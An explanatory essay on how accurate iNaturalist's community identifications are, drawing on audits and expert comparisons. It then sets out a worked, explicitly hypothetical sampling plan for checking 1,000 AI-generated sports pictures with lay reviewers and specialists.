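iNaturalist has audited the results by asking experienced users to check random samples. For iNaturalist's *We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!*, 887 people checked 1,000 records, with about four people for each one. They had each previously been first to suggest an identification in that group of organisms, which others then confirmed, at least three times. Of the Research Grade records, 95% were correct, 2% were wrong and 3% were uncertain.

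A later audit of 10,000 records also found 95% accuracy overall, but only 81% for common European fungi (iNaturalist, 2024). The overall average is high partly because so many records show common, easily recognised species such as mallards. In the first audit, the Research Grade sample included only six fungi. Five were correctly identified, which gave a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 100%. iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) said the samples of rare species were still too small for confident estimates after four audits and 22,000 records.

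Outside experts have reached similar figures for some groups and much lower ones for others. Botany One's *The Wisdom of Green-Thumbed Crowds Brings Expertise to Western Australia* describes an Australian study in which about 50 experts reviewed plant records from three national parks.

| Records | Correct |
|---|---|
| Western Australian plants, Research Grade | 97% |
| Western Australian plants, not yet confirmed | 88% |
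| Sundews in the same study | 99% |
| *Geleznowia*, a genus of shrubs in the same study | 71% |
| Birds in another comparison with experts | 91% |
| Insects in that comparison | 65% |

The last two rows come from *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, a forum post whose writer warned of serious problems with the method. Northern flying squirrels, which closely resemble southern ones, had an error rate of about 20% in *Community Science*, while unmistakable small mammals had an error rate near zero.

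The plant genus *Geleznowia* looks like a case where reviewers share a blind spot. Botanists used to recognise only one species, so anyone who knew the genus could name the plant. A revision in 2023 raised the number to seven, so people who had learned the old name would all make the same mistake, and a second vote from another of them would confirm it.

Two people who agree on an identification can also be relying on the same source. According to *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs*, users sometimes confirm wrong identifications suggested by the site's AI. The AI tends to suggest European or North American species even for animals in Brazil. Reviewers in the audits can also see earlier identifications, so their judgements aren't fully independent either. Several participants asked for a blind test.

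iNaturalist's success probably depends more on who identifies each record than on its voting rule. Users choose which records to identify, so a person who knows only dragonflies can skip the fungi. Callaghan and colleagues note that most identifiers are experienced. When the audits assigned records to people, some complained about getting species from places they didn't know. One organiser said he was happy to identify a certain ghost crab in eastern Australia, where it has two possible look-alikes, but not in South-East Asia, where it has about six. The audits first matched people to groups of organisms, then also took account of the continent and later the country.

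A publisher could copy iNaturalist by letting reviewers answer "I don't know" and pass a picture on. But iNaturalist users only have to identify a real organism in a photograph. A reviewer of a generated picture has to check everything in it, and may not realise which parts require knowledge they lack.

### A review plan for 1,000 sports pictures

Suppose a publisher has used AI to generate 1,000 pictures, 250 each of football, road cycling, gymnastics and surfing, and needs to check only their accuracy. The results below are invented, but the time per picture is based on *A Method for Conveying Confidence in iNaturalist Observations*, in which specialists took an average of 1.5 minutes to assess each of 957 records of marine species.

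One specialist in each sport spends an hour writing a checklist. The publisher then tests the lay reviewers with planted errors and reassigns any checklist questions the lay reviewers can't answer reliably to the specialists.

Two lay reviewers check every picture for artefacts and checklist errors, and the publisher rejects a picture if either objects. This rule throws away some sound pictures, but generated pictures are easy to replace. The rule would work poorly for genuine photographs like Randy Dible's. Suppose the reviewers reject 50 pictures in each sport, leaving 800.

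The specialists then check a random 40 of the remaining 200 pictures in their own sport.

| Sport | Errors in the 40 checked | Estimated errors in all 200 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0 | 0, but possibly as many as 12 | Publish the rest |
| Road cycling | 2 | 10 | Publish the rest, except for important uses |
| Gymnastics | 6 | 30 | Check the other 160 |
| Surfing | 10 | 50 | Check the other 160 |

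At 1.5 minutes per picture, the samples take four hours and the further checks take eight. If the estimates are right, the specialists find 82 errors. They would find about 54 if they spread the same 480 checks at random over all 800 pictures.

A second surfer spends another hour on the 40 surfing pictures in the sample, without seeing the first surfer's answers. Suppose this surfer finds nine errors, eight of which the first surfer also found. The first surfer therefore catches about 89% of the errors that surfers can see, which suggests that about five remain in the surfing pictures after the publisher has removed all those that either surfer found. If the gymnastics specialist is equally good, about four errors remain in the gymnastics pictures, and about eight remain in the unchecked cycling pictures. The publisher is left with 717 pictures, of which perhaps 2% or 3% contain an error,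 not counting errors that the specialists can't see or any in the unchecked football pictures.

Some pictures should go to a specialist whatever the sample shows. A wrong chain matters more in a bicycle repair manual than in a decorative banner. Specialists also need a way to say they can't tell. In the marine study, they couldn't assess 37% of the records because the photographs were too poor or the species required a molecular test. A publisher can replace a generated picture that nobody can judge, though the replacement needs checking too.

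The plan uses 13 hours of specialist checking, plus four for the checklists. Having specialists check all 800 pictures would take 20 hours, so a publisher who can afford the difference may prefer to do that. Sampling saves far more time on a larger collection. With 80,000 pictures left after lay review, a full check would take 2,000 hours, but checking samples of 40 in each sport would still take four. If a quarter of the sampled surfing pictures were wrong, the publisher could buy photographs of surfing instead.
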